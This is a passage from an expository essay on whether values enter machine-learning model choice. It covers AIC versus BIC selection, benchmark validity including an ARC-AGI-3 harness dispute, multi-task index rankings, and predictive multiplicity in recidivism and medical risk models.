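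Developers can follow Jeffrey's advice by training a model to report each patient's probability of cancer. A hospital that considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm then calls back everyone whose probability is above 20 per cent, by the same calculation that gave the bank its cut-off. A hospital that considers the errors equally bad uses 50 per cent. Both hospitals can use the same model without building their own penalties into its training. Supporters of COMPAS can argue similarly, since Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes assessment as the first of five steps and leaves interpretation, planning and action to the staff.

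Rudner had foreseen this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is right, and could be wrong. Jeffrey's supporters answer that having a certain degree of confidence is not the same as accepting anything. Daniel Steel, whom Karaca quotes, objects that working out a probability requires scientists to accept data, background knowledge and a statistical model, any of which could be wrong in ways that hurt people. The reference class problem is an example, since somebody has to choose which borrowers to compare an applicant with before reporting her risk. But this objection shows only that reporting a probability involves choices. A bank could choose a comparison because it has predicted best in the past, which is an epistemic reason.

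Johnson allows that computers may come closer than people to the ideal reasoner who merely updates probabilities, and leaves the question open. Her main answer is that, in practice, most machine-learning systems do more than report probabilities, because their owners use them to sort, label and refuse people automatically. She also cites evidence that even where a human makes the final decision, as with COMPAS, risk scores sway judges and often widen disparities in sentencing. This evidence gives developers a reason to care how their scores are used, but it doesn't refute Jeffrey, who was describing how scientists and decision-makers could divide their work.

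Jeffrey was also less confident than later writers suggest. Sterkenburg notes that Jeffrey described the reporting of probabilities as a view we "seem to have been driven to", and said it had "great difficulties".

### Learning rules and domain assumptions

In a version of his paper dated December 2025, Sterkenburg focuses his reply to Johnson on the demarcation argument. He objects that Johnson's argument obscures the epistemic reasons developers have for what they do, but he doesn't claim that machine learning is value-free.

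He begins by asking what "value-laden" means, using a distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward. Values can be causes or effects of a choice, or reasons for it. If causes and effects count, every choice in machine learning is trivially value-laden, because somebody wanted the system and it affects somebody. The interesting question is whether values are always among the reasons. Ward also distinguishes the reasons that motivate people from the reasons that justify what they do. A politician who owns nursing homes may be motivated by money to vote for better elderly care, although the need for better care justifies the vote.

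Sterkenburg then narrows the question to the learning algorithm. The complaint about COMPAS concerns a trained model's errors, and he thinks fairness criteria and loss functions are better seen as part of the goal. A hospital that counts each missed cancer as four errors has set a goal for its model. The gap between data and model arises only when the hospital has to find a model that achieves this goal for new patients.

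Next he divides the learning algorithm into a general rule and a set of assumptions about the domain, the subject matter of the predictions, as he and Grünwald did with empirical risk minimisation and its model class. In Bayesian learning, the assumptions take the form of a prior, the probability given to a hypothesis *H* before seeing the evidence *E*. The rule is to replace that probability with

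*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*)

For example, 2 per cent of the people in the hospital's test have cancer. Model E flags 75 per cent of those with cancer and 2.5 per cent of everyone. A flag from E therefore raises the probability that a person has cancer from 2 per cent to 0.75 × 0.02/0.025, or 60 per cent.

Sterkenburg argues that each part has epistemic support. The general rules have justifications that do not mention any particular society. Empirical risk minimisation has its guarantee of a risk close to the lowest in the class. For Bayesian learning, one argument is that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose money, and another is that their beliefs are less accurate than they could be. The demarcation argument relies on the social setting in which people choose their standards, but a developer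 in any setting can appeal to these results. (Some critics consider the argument from betting more practical than epistemic.)

Modelers make assumptions about the domain for epistemic reasons, as when the bank assumes that more debt never lowers the risk of default because it believes this is true. Nobody can justify such a belief in a way that answers Hume's skepticism about induction, but Sterkenburg argues that this alone does not bring in values, since moral values would not answer Hume either.

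Johnson has a possible answer in a footnote, where she suggests that justification has to stop somewhere and that the decision where to stop is surely practical. Sterkenburg replies that this presupposes that designers have to make such a decision. His reply is convincing for ordinary beliefs. A loan officer who thinks debt makes default more likely has usually not considered how far back the reasons for this belief go, let alone decided where to stop.

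### A digit recogniser from 1989

Sterkenburg tests his account on a program for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1989. The program had to learn from labelled images of single digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, how to read new ones. The images came from zip codes on letters that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York.

LeCun's team built what they knew about images into the structure of a neural network. A curve or the end of a stroke helps to identify a digit, so the network detects small local features before combining them. A detector that is useful in one corner of an image is probably useful in the others, so the network applies the same detector everywhere. A 7 is still a 7 if the writer places it slightly to the left, so small shifts should make little difference. Networks with this structure are called convolutional networks, and this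 was one of the first to recognise images.

The shared detectors also reduce the number of weights the network has to learn. For example, a detector that examines 25 pixels at a time in 64 positions needs 25 weights if they are the same everywhere, but 1,600 if each position has its own. The team explained that fewer free parameters mean a lower VC dimension and a better chance of reading new digits correctly, which is learning theory's argument for simple classes. Their reasons for the network's basic design were therefore epistemic, since they expected a network that reflected their beliefs about images to be more accurate.

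Other decisions had different reasons. The team wanted few misclassified digits but minimised squared error, because the method that adjusts the weights needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights, and a count of errors can only change in whole numbers. They also had to choose a mathematical function for the network's units and a range for the random starting weights. Some of these choices had partly epistemic reasons, but no argument about accuracy showed that one option was best.

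Sterkenburg therefore concedes that practical choices bring non-epistemic reasons into every real learning algorithm. He also admits that his boundary between setting the goal and designing the algorithm is hard to maintain, since the team chose squared error partly to suit their training method. If choices at different stages affect one another, social and ethical concerns may well influence the learning algorithm too. He does not answer the argument from inductive risk, which he says many consider the strongest argument of this kind. But he rejects the idea that epistemic reasons reduce to values, and the digit recogniser example supports this view.

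### Moral values, convenience, cost and chance

Sterkenburg and Johnson thus agree that real systems involve non-epistemic choices, but "non-epistemic" covers very different things. A hospital that treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as a false alarm has made a moral judgment. A bank that sets its penalties by how much financial risk it will accept is pursuing its own interest, although Karaca calls this a social value too. LeCun's team chose squared error for convenience, and another team might choose a small network because a large one costs too much to train. Random starting weights leave part of the result to chance. Nobody prefers the particular numbers drawn, so those numbers don't reflect anyone's values.

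Philosophers disagree about whether to group conventional and pragmatic reasons with values. Sterkenburg leaves the matter open, but mentions that Henschen separates them and that Brown considers pragmatic considerations "no less problematic than other nonepistemic values". Brown has a point about consequences. A developer may keep a program's default setting of equal penalties purely from habit, but patients will miss treatment just as they would if the developer had deliberately decided that missed cancers hardly matter.

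But the distinction helps people decide what to do next. If a hospital has made a moral judgment about missed cancers, it can explain the judgment to patients, who may disagree. If a developer chose a setting for convenience, colleagues can try another setting and see whether the predictions change. If chance played a part, they can train the model again from different starting weights. Calling all of these value judgments suggests that they all need a moral defence, when some need only further testing.

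Whether model choice always involves values depends on what counts as a value. If convenience and cost count, Sterkenburg's concession comes close to Johnson's conclusion for any real system. If only moral and social values count, the demarcation argument doesn't show that they are always among a developer's reasons. The argument from inductive risk is stronger, but it applies only where somebody acts on the predictions and the available models make different kinds of error. Many of the systems Johnson has in mind meet both conditions. Choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models would also be a moral choice, but a developer could make it without giving up any accuracy.

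*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* declares the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning and asks which values should play a part. Some of the answers it surveys approve or reject particular values, such as fairness, and others look at the consequences. Douglas looks at the role a value plays. She holds that values may help decide how much evidence people need, but may not directly decide whether to accept a claim. On her view, a hospital that is very worried about missing a cancer may call back everyone with a risk above 20 per cent, but it may not tell a patient that her risk is 30 per cent when the evidence supports 10.

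## When accepted criteria pick different winners

Even a bank that has decided how bad each kind of error is may not find a single best model, because there are several accepted ways to score models. Statisticians use various formulas to rank models fitted to the same data, and AI developers compare their systems on dozens of public benchmarks. The formulas or the benchmarks often agree. When they don't, someone has to choose a criterion before anyone can name the best model.

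### Two formulas and two scorecards

Two of the most widely used formulas are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters in a model, *n* is the number of records, and *L* is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed data. A lower total is better. Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to the data at hand, so both formulas add a penalty for each one. The penalty is 2 in the AIC and ln *n* in the BIC, so the BIC penalty is larger when there are eight or more records.

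Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans and two scorecards, one with three more parameters than the other. The extra parameters raise ln *L* by 5, which lowers −2 ln *L* by 10. The AIC penalty for them is 6, so the longer scorecard wins by 4. The BIC penalty is 3 × ln 1,000, or about 20.7, so the shorter one wins by about 10.7. With 1,000 loans and three extra parameters, the two criteria pick different scorecards whenever the gain in ln *L* is between 3 and about 10.4.

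The formulas have different purposes. The AIC is meant for prediction. It estimates which model comes closest to the true distribution *f*, where the distance to a model's distribution *g* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*f*, *g*) = ∫ *f*(*x*) ln( *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) ) d*x*

For outcomes such as default and repayment, a sum replaces the integral. If 20 per cent of borrowers default and a model assigns everyone a 30 per cent risk, the divergence is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7), or about 0.026. If the model assigns everyone a 25 per cent risk, the divergence falls to about 0.007, and it is zero only if the assigned risk is 20 per cent.

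The BIC is meant for finding the true model, if it is one of the candidates. When two candidates both contain the true distribution, the probability that the simpler one has the lower BIC approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. This is not true of the AIC. If the longer scorecard's three extra parameters are useless, standard large-sample theory gives it about an 11 per cent chance of having the lower AIC, however many loans the bank collects. Its chance of having the lower BIC is about 1 in 8,000 with 1,000 loans and shrinks towards zero with more.

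If the extra inputs improve predictions a little, a bank that relied on the BIC would still leave them out until it had enough loans. If the gain in ln *L* grew in proportion to the number of loans, it would be about 20 with 4,000 loans. That is above the 12.4 that the BIC would then require, so both formulas would select the longer scorecard.

Other common rules add to the disagreement. A significance test asks how often useless parameters would produce a gain at least as large as the observed one, which here is about 1.9 per cent of the time. Akaike weights convert differences in AIC into shares that add up to 1, and some scientists read a model's weight as the probability that it is the closest candidate to the truth. Here is how five rules judge the same two scorecards:

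| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest AIC | longer scorecard, by 4 |
| Significance test at the 5 per cent level | longer scorecard |
| Significance test at the 1 per cent level | shorter scorecard |
| Akaike weight of at least 0.95 | no winner (the longer scorecard has 0.88) |
| Lowest BIC | shorter scorecard, by 10.7 |

### The problem of unequal evidence

Sterner and Lidgard, in *Objectivity and Underdetermination in Statistical Model Selection*, argue that the right criterion for choosing a model can depend on beliefs that the data do not settle. They describe scientists who share the same data and candidate models, and who all want to know which model the evidence supports. The scientists disagree only about whether the true distribution is among the candidates. That disagreement can give them good reasons to use different criteria, which can then select different models. Sterner and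 Lidgard call this "the problem of unequal evidence". It differs from the tie between theories that philosophers usually discuss as underdetermination, because each scientist finds a clear winner, though not the same one.

One example comes from the study of fossils. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that species change mostly in short bursts, when one lineage splits from another, and hardly change in between. This theory, punctuated equilibrium, contradicted the older view that change is gradual. To test it, paleobiologists measure a trait, such as the curvature of a shell or the width of a molar, in successive layers of sediment. They ask which of three models best describes the series of averages: stasis (little net change), steady change in one direction, or a random walk. They have such series for several hundred lineages and broadly agree on the measurements.

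Researchers do not agree on how to choose among the three models. Early studies tested whether a series differed significantly from a random walk, but these tests often missed real differences. In 2006 Gene Hunt introduced a method that gives each series the model with the best AIC score. Melanie Hopkins and Lidgard later required the winner to be much better supported than the runner-up. Kjetil Voje added tests of whether the winning model fits the data adequately, since the best of the three can still fit poorly. Michael Cullan, Lidgard and Sterner developed a procedure that controls the rate of false positives. They showed that the choice of method changes the result for some lineages.

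Behind these methods lie different views of what the three models are. Sterner and Lidgard distinguish four positions:

- The truth, at least in outline, is among the candidates.
- It is missing from the candidates, but some other finite list would contain it.
- No finite list contains it, though an endless series of ever more complex models comes as close as one likes.
- No list of models contains it, even an infinite one.

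David Cox, who had been hostile to Breiman, gave a reason to prefer models that might be true. If investigators cannot use a model to simulate data, he asked, "how can 'Nature' have used anything like that method"? The ecologist David Anderson took the opposite view, writing that "full reality is unlikely to be parameterized".

Investigators can partly test which position is right. They can check whether a model's assumptions, such as a constant variance, are consistent with the data. They can also compute a "parametricness index", which compares the best model with models that have one parameter fewer. As data accumulate, the index tends towards 1 if the best model keeps getting more complex, and grows without limit if the same model stays best. But the results may be inconclusive, as when a test gives a *p*-value of 0.06 against a threshold of 0.05, or the index takes a middling value.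 A model can also appear to be true when it is only the one that keeps being selected. In such cases scientists rely on general expectations about whether nature is simple or complex.

The fossil example shows that the problem can arise, but not how much it has mattered. Sterner and Lidgard acknowledge that nobody knows how the choice of method affects the larger conclusions about punctuated equilibrium. When they wrote, nobody had used the BIC on these series, so the textbook conflict between AIC and BIC was still hypothetical. They also trace the disagreement to beliefs about nature rather than to moral or political values. This fits Sterkenburg's reply to Dotan that assumptions about the subject matter can fill the gap between data and model.

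### When it is enough to say that the questions differ

One reply is that AIC and BIC don't conflict, because they serve different purposes. AIC helps to predict new cases, while BIC helps to identify the process that produced the data. A true model can predict worse than a false one when data are scarce, because errors in estimating its many parameters outweigh what it gets right. On this view, the bank in the example has a different best model for each purpose.

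This reply is incomplete because the purpose doesn't always determine the criterion, as mathematical results that Sterner and Lidgard review show. When prediction is the only goal and the finite list of candidates includes the truth, prediction error under the BIC falls as fast as under the best possible procedure for whatever distribution is true. If the list doesn't include the truth, the AIC has this advantage instead. So two people who care only about prediction can still disagree about the criterion because they disagree about whether the truth is among the candidates.

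Scientists who want protection against the worst case still have to choose between the AIC and the BIC, even though the two can be combined. Jie Ding and colleagues devised a "bridge criterion" that uses the BIC if the BIC keeps selecting the same model on different resamples of the data, and the AIC otherwise. It achieves the best rate of improvement for each particular truth, but not the best worst-case performance. The AIC does guarantee the best worst-case performance when no finite list of models contains the truth.

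For a bank, though, the reply is usually good enough. The bank wants predictions, and new loans arrive every month, so it can test both scorecards on borrowers whose data wasn't used to build either one. This comparison works even if neither scorecard is true. A paleobiologist with one short series of fossils has no new cases to test the models on, and wants to know what happened to the lineage as well as to predict its next layer. In that situation, the choice of criterion can affect the conclusion in a way that nobody can check.

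### What a benchmark score measures

Like the bank, most machine-learning researchers compare models on held-out data. They don't have to choose a penalty for complexity, but they still have to choose the data, the metric and the test conditions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats the resulting score as a measurement of how a model performs on a particular dataset and learning problem. A claim about an ability, such as recognising objects, requires further assumptions. Psychologists have long faced the same question about intelligence tests. They ask whether a test measures what its name suggests, and call this construct validity.

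Accuracy and the F-score, the two most common types of metric, can rank models differently even on one dataset. The F-score leaves out the cases a model correctly does not flag. It equals 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of cases correctly flagged, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of misses. Of the cancer-screening models E and F, F is slightly more accurate. But E finds 150 of the 200 cancers and F finds 110, which gives E an F-score of 0.67 and F only 0.61. The rankings differ even though both metrics give a miss and a false alarm equal weight.

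*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examines which metrics researchers report and how. The sample was 200 papers on language and computer vision from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021, of which 195 evaluated a model. Accuracy or error rate appeared in 76 papers, and the F-score or a close relative in 74. Researchers tested on data from the same distribution as the training data in 175 papers, and 53 papers included a test on data from a different distribution. Only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave any kind of error bar. None of the 73 papers from one major vision conference reported significance, although phrases like "significantly better" were fairly common across the sample.

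Hutchinson and colleagues think such habits suit research on learning algorithms better than decisions about using a model. Someone who treats accuracy as a guide to whether a model is fit for use has to make six assumptions:

1. Only consequences matter, and not, for example, how developers obtained the data.
2. The predictions and the correct answers are all that matters about the setting.
3. The inputs no longer matter once the model has made its prediction, so nobody needs separate results for different groups.
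4. A single number can sum up the effects on everyone.
5. All errors are equally bad.
6. The test data resemble the cases the model will meet.

The list is useful because an evaluation can drop one assumption and keep the others. For example, a robustness test on unusual images drops the sixth assumption but may still weight all errors equally.

Their survey is now dated, and it covered research papers rather than company announcements. Some later reports are more careful. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), from a company that runs its own benchmarks, gives a range with each score on a second benchmark, APEX-Agents. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6 per cent, plus or minus 3.9 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 45.0, plus or minus 4.1. If these are 95 per cent ranges from independent tests, the uncertainty in the 4.6-point gap is about 5.7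 points either way, so the order could be due to chance. Both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might settle the question.

### Rankings that survive a new test set

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this and still trust the rankings. They argue that changing the dataset may greatly change the models' absolute scores without changing their order. For example, two models that score 80 and 75 per cent on one dataset might score 68 and 62 on a harder one, and the first would still rank higher.

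In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small images), by closely following the original collection procedures. Researchers had reused the original test sets for years, so their models might have become good only at those images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the models ranked in much the same order, and improvements on the old test sets went with even larger improvements on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to overfitting on the old test sets.

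Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. For *ImageNot* (2024), Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt built a dataset as large as ImageNet but unlike it in most other ways. They retrained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

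These results are evidence against the claim that leaderboards mostly reward luck or familiarity with a test set. They are less helpful for choosing between models with similar scores. Models from a decade of research differ by many percentage points, so their overall ranking can hold even if models half a point apart swap places. The studies also compared models on the same kind of task, under the same conditions and with the same metric. Replacing the test images checks whether a model that wins under one criterion keeps winning under it, not whether it would also win under a different one.

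### A reversal on ARC-AGI-3

Two language models released in November 2026 show how a change of conditions can reverse a ranking. Both were tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games, all of which people can solve. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and on how few actions the player needs.

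A model plays a game through a harness, the software that passes it the state of the game and returns its moves. ARC Prize uses a standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. Another harness, the provider adapter, uses features that the model's developer has built. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

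*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard harness. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on that harness and 100 per cent on the setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's summary table, *Results*, lists 100.00 per cent for GPT-6.2 and 97.72 per cent for Fable 5.2. It doesn't name the setups, but Fable's figure is so far above 79 that it presumably also comes from an adapted one. Fable therefore leads by 8.7 points when both use the standard harness, and Astra leads by 2.3 points in the table.

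ARC Prize published a fuller comparison for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's models have settings for how much reasoning they do before each answer, and the scores for some of them were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

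The effort setting made a difference of 45 points on the standard harness and almost none on the adapter. The best run on the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run on the standard harness.

The two companies had already had a similar dispute that summer. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a record at the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI then ran its model with its own software and reported a higher score than Anthropic's. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize answered that a standard approach, without settings specific to one provider, makes the comparison fair.

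Both arguments are sound, because they support different comparisons. The standard scores show which model copes better with the same bare interface. For a customer who will use each model through its developer's software, the adapted scores are more useful. ARC Prize now says the harnesses are for answering two different questions, and has promised to report both results with clear labels. Unlike in the fossil case, pointing out that the questions differ nearly resolves the dispute, because anyone can run both tests and publish both scores.

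The foundation's summary table shows OpenAI's models rising from 7.78 per cent in July to 99.95 per cent in September, but the July model played on the official harness and the September model on the adapter. On the official harness, the September model scored 62.7 per cent, a much smaller but still large improvement in two months.

### Many tasks in one ranking

An index that combines many benchmarks may not settle such disputes. The company Artificial Analysis publishes one based on nine sets of tests, and Fable 5.2 led it in November 2026 with a score of 65. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, points out that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach that score. O'Shei thinks that is acceptable for overnight work, such as searching legal documents, but not for a program that has to respond while a person waits. According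 to Mowshowitz, Fable scored 62 at a lower effort setting, level with its closest rivals.

Other indexes ranked the models differently. Mowshowitz reports that Astra and Fable were level on the research group Epoch AI's index, and that Astra was well ahead on the GDPx benchmark. Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 also stayed ahead of Fable on two benchmarks in which a judge grades the finished work, and Mowshowitz prefers Opus for editing.

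Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of tasks, and some from how the scores are combined. If model P scores 90, 60 and 60 on three tasks and model Q scores 65 on each, P has the higher average, 70 to 65, but Q wins two of the three tasks. Averaging the scores assumes that a point on one task is worth a point on any other, which is hard to defend when one task is solving puzzles and another is reviewing contracts. Ranking the models on each task and averaging the ranks avoids that assumption.

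Stranger still, adding a model can reverse the order of two others when models are compared by average rank. Suppose Q beats P on three tasks out of five and P beats Q on the other two. Q leads with an average rank of 1.4 to P's 1.6. Now add a third model, R, that finishes between P and Q on the two tasks P wins and last on the other three. Q drops from second to third on two tasks, so its average rank worsens to 1.8, while P's stays at 1.6. P now leads, although neither P nor Q has changed and R loses to Q on most tasks.

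In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt compare benchmarks to elections, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They apply Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third. In seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, they found that the more the order of models varied from task to task, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall order.

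An index that combines results from several tasks gives a stable ranking if all the tasks rank the models alike, but then one task would have given nearly the same answer. If the tasks test different abilities, the index covers more of what customers want, but its ranking depends more on how the designers add up the results. A customer who mainly needs contracts reviewed can ignore the index and look at the results for that task.

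## How far equally accurate models disagree, and whether more data helps

A bank that has fixed its population, inputs, penalties and criterion may still find several models tied. The bank's models A and B tied but disagreed about 160 of 1,000 applicants. Researchers have found that such disagreement affects anywhere from a few per cent of people to nearly everyone, depending on the data and how they count.

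### Counting the people affected

To count them, researchers need an exact definition of the Rashomon set. Let *F* be the model class, *L*(*f*) the measured loss of a model *f*, and *f*₀ the model in *F* with the lowest measured loss, which serves as the baseline. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

*G*(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*₀) + ε }

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of disagreement within this set. The ambiguity rate is the share of people whose prediction at least one model in the set would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model from the set. For *n* people with inputs *x*ᵢ,

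ambiguity rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ max over *f* of 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *f*₀(*x*ᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over *f* of (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *f*₀(*x*ᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. For the ambiguity rate, a different model may reverse each person's prediction, whereas for discrepancy a single model has to produce all the changes.

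An artificial example from Marx and colleagues, adapted here to borrowers, shows how much the two can differ. A bank has 100 past borrowers, 25 in each of four groups defined by whether they were under 30 and whether they were self-employed. Borrowers who were under 30 or self-employed, but not both, defaulted, and the rest repaid. Scorecards that add or subtract points for each trait cannot reproduce this pattern, so even the best misclassify one group.

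| Group | Outcome | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 | Card 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | repay | repay | repay | repay | **default** |
| Under 30 only | default | default | default | **repay** | default |
| Self-employed only | default | default | **repay** | default | default |
| Both | repay | **default** | repay | repay | repay |

Each card is 75 per cent accurate, with its error in bold. Any two of them disagree about 50 borrowers, so discrepancy is 50 per cent. The ambiguity rate is 100 per cent, because whichever card the bank uses, every borrower would get a different prediction from at least one of the others.

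The models' error rates limit their discrepancy. If two yes-or-no classifiers have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and both misclassify a share *b* of people, they disagree about a share *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*. If each has a 20 per cent error rate, they disagree about at most 40 per cent of people, which happens when they share no errors. If the second model's error rate may be higher by the tolerance ε, the maximum rises to 2*e*₁ + ε. The ambiguity rate has no such limit. If five models each misclassify a different fifth of the applicants, every applicant's prediction depends on the choice of model.

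### Predicting who will reoffend

Marx and colleagues applied both measures to eight American datasets about defendants and former prisoners, each with 5,380 to 114,522 records. The best linear models misclassified 31 to 38 per cent of the training cases. To find the ambiguity rate, the researchers took each person in turn and searched for the most accurate linear model that reversed that person's prediction. They counted the person as ambiguous if that model's error rate was within one percentage point of the baseline's.

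The ambiguity rate was between 4 and 53 per cent, depending on the dataset. On a dataset built from ProPublica's COMPAS records, it was 44 per cent, and discrepancy was 17 per cent. Marx and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation on the same records, fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties on the weights and comparing those that were nearly as accurate as the best. This method found an ambiguity rate of only 10 per cent and discrepancy of 7 per cent. So a developer who trains many models and sees little disagreement may have missed the models that disagree.

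The choice of tolerance matters because, as Ganesh and colleagues note, both measures can only stay the same or rise as the Rashomon set grows. A generous tolerance can therefore produce an alarming figure, and one percentage point may seem arbitrary. Marx and colleagues recommend basing the tolerance on the uncertainty in the measured error, so that the set is likely to include the model that will do best in use. By that standard, one point was modest for the COMPAS records. The model that changed the most predictions misclassified 34.5 per cent of the test cases, the baseline misclassified 33.4 per cent, and the two disagreed on 15.1 per cent. With roughly 1,076 test cases, the standard error of the difference in error rates is about 1.2 points, so the observed difference of 1.1 points is too small to show which model was better.

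Some developers instead choose a tolerance because they would give up a point of accuracy for a simpler or fairer model. The objection applies more strongly to them, because testing cannot show how much accuracy simplicity is worth.

A more recent study, Singh and Castillo's *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), found much more agreement. Prison staff in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The study used records of 17,542 releases there between 2010 and 2019, each with 43 facts such as the prisoner's level of education and age when their criminal activity began. The label was whether the person committed a crime within five years of release and went back to prison for it.

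Singh and Castillo built simple scoring systems in which unfavourable facts can add whole numbers of points but never subtract them. They ran the search for these systems from ten random seeds. Around each result, they looked for models that were at most one percentage point worse on the training data and had nearly the smallest gaps in error rates between groups. They tested the resulting 78 models on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019. On average, two of the models gave the same prediction for 91 per cent of these people.

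To judge whether 91 per cent is high, they worked out the lowest agreement that is mathematically possible. If *r* of *K* models misclassify a person, *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. Total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. Let μ be the average number of models that misclassify a person and δ the fractional part of μ. Then

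average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(*K* − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [*K*(*K* − 1)/2]

For two models with 20 per cent error, μ and δ are both 0.4 and the formula gives 0.6, which matches the 40 per cent ceiling. For 78 models with 35 per cent error, about the test error of the scoring systems the search started from, it gives 0.54. The actual figure was far higher because the models mostly made the same mistakes, even though they weighted the 43 facts very differently.

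The 91 per cent describes an average pair of models, whereas the 44 per cent from the COMPAS records counts everyone whose prediction any model in the set would change. The comparable figure for Catalonia is about 30 per cent, because all 78 models agreed about nearly 70 per cent of the people. Among the models Singh and Castillo would have accepted, the true figure could be higher, since they did not search, person by person, for one that would reverse the prediction. They suggest that their extra requirements helped to produce agreement, because earlier researchers had accepted any model that was accurate enough.

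### Risk estimates and borderline cases

Two models can make identical yes-or-no predictions and still assign very different probabilities. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, give an artificial example in which one model puts a person's risk at 9.3 per cent and another, almost as good, puts it at 40 per cent. They adapted the two measures to such cases by counting a change only if the estimate moves by at least a chosen amount. With a tolerance of 1 per cent and a minimum change of 20 percentage points, three of their seven real datasets gave these results:

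| Prediction task | Ambiguity rate | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For nearly every apnoea patient, some near-best model gives a very different risk, but no single model does so for more than 1.2 per cent of patients. The second measure, discrepancy, is relevant to a clinic considering replacing its model, and here it gives little cause for worry. The first, ambiguity, is more relevant to a patient who asks how well the data support her own risk estimate.

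Ambiguity can affect some groups more than others. On the rearrest data, the ambiguity rate was 98 per cent for Hispanic people, 49 per cent for white people and 39 per cent for black people. In yes-or-no predictions of violent crime, Marx and colleagues had instead found a higher rate for black defendants (72.9 per cent) than for white ones (37.2 per cent). In simulations by Watson-Daniels and colleagues, a small group whose inputs followed a different pattern from the majority's was more likely to receive ambiguous predictions.

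Disagreement is also concentrated among borderline cases. Singh and Castillo found that the people about whom their models disagreed had scores close to the cut-off on average. In the breast-cancer data, every patient to whom the baseline gave a risk between 45 and 55 per cent was ambiguous. By definition, some near-best model moved each of those estimates by at least 20 points, so a patient at 50 per cent could have received 30 or less, or 70 or more, from another model. Some people see no need to worry about disagreement over borderline cases, but Watson-Daniels and colleagues see no reason to treat ambiguity as less of a problem for these patients, and say its importance depends on the risk at which people act. If a hospital calls back everyone above 20 per cent, disagreement around 50 per cent may change nothing, while a smaller disagreement around 20 per cent determines who gets a second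 scan.

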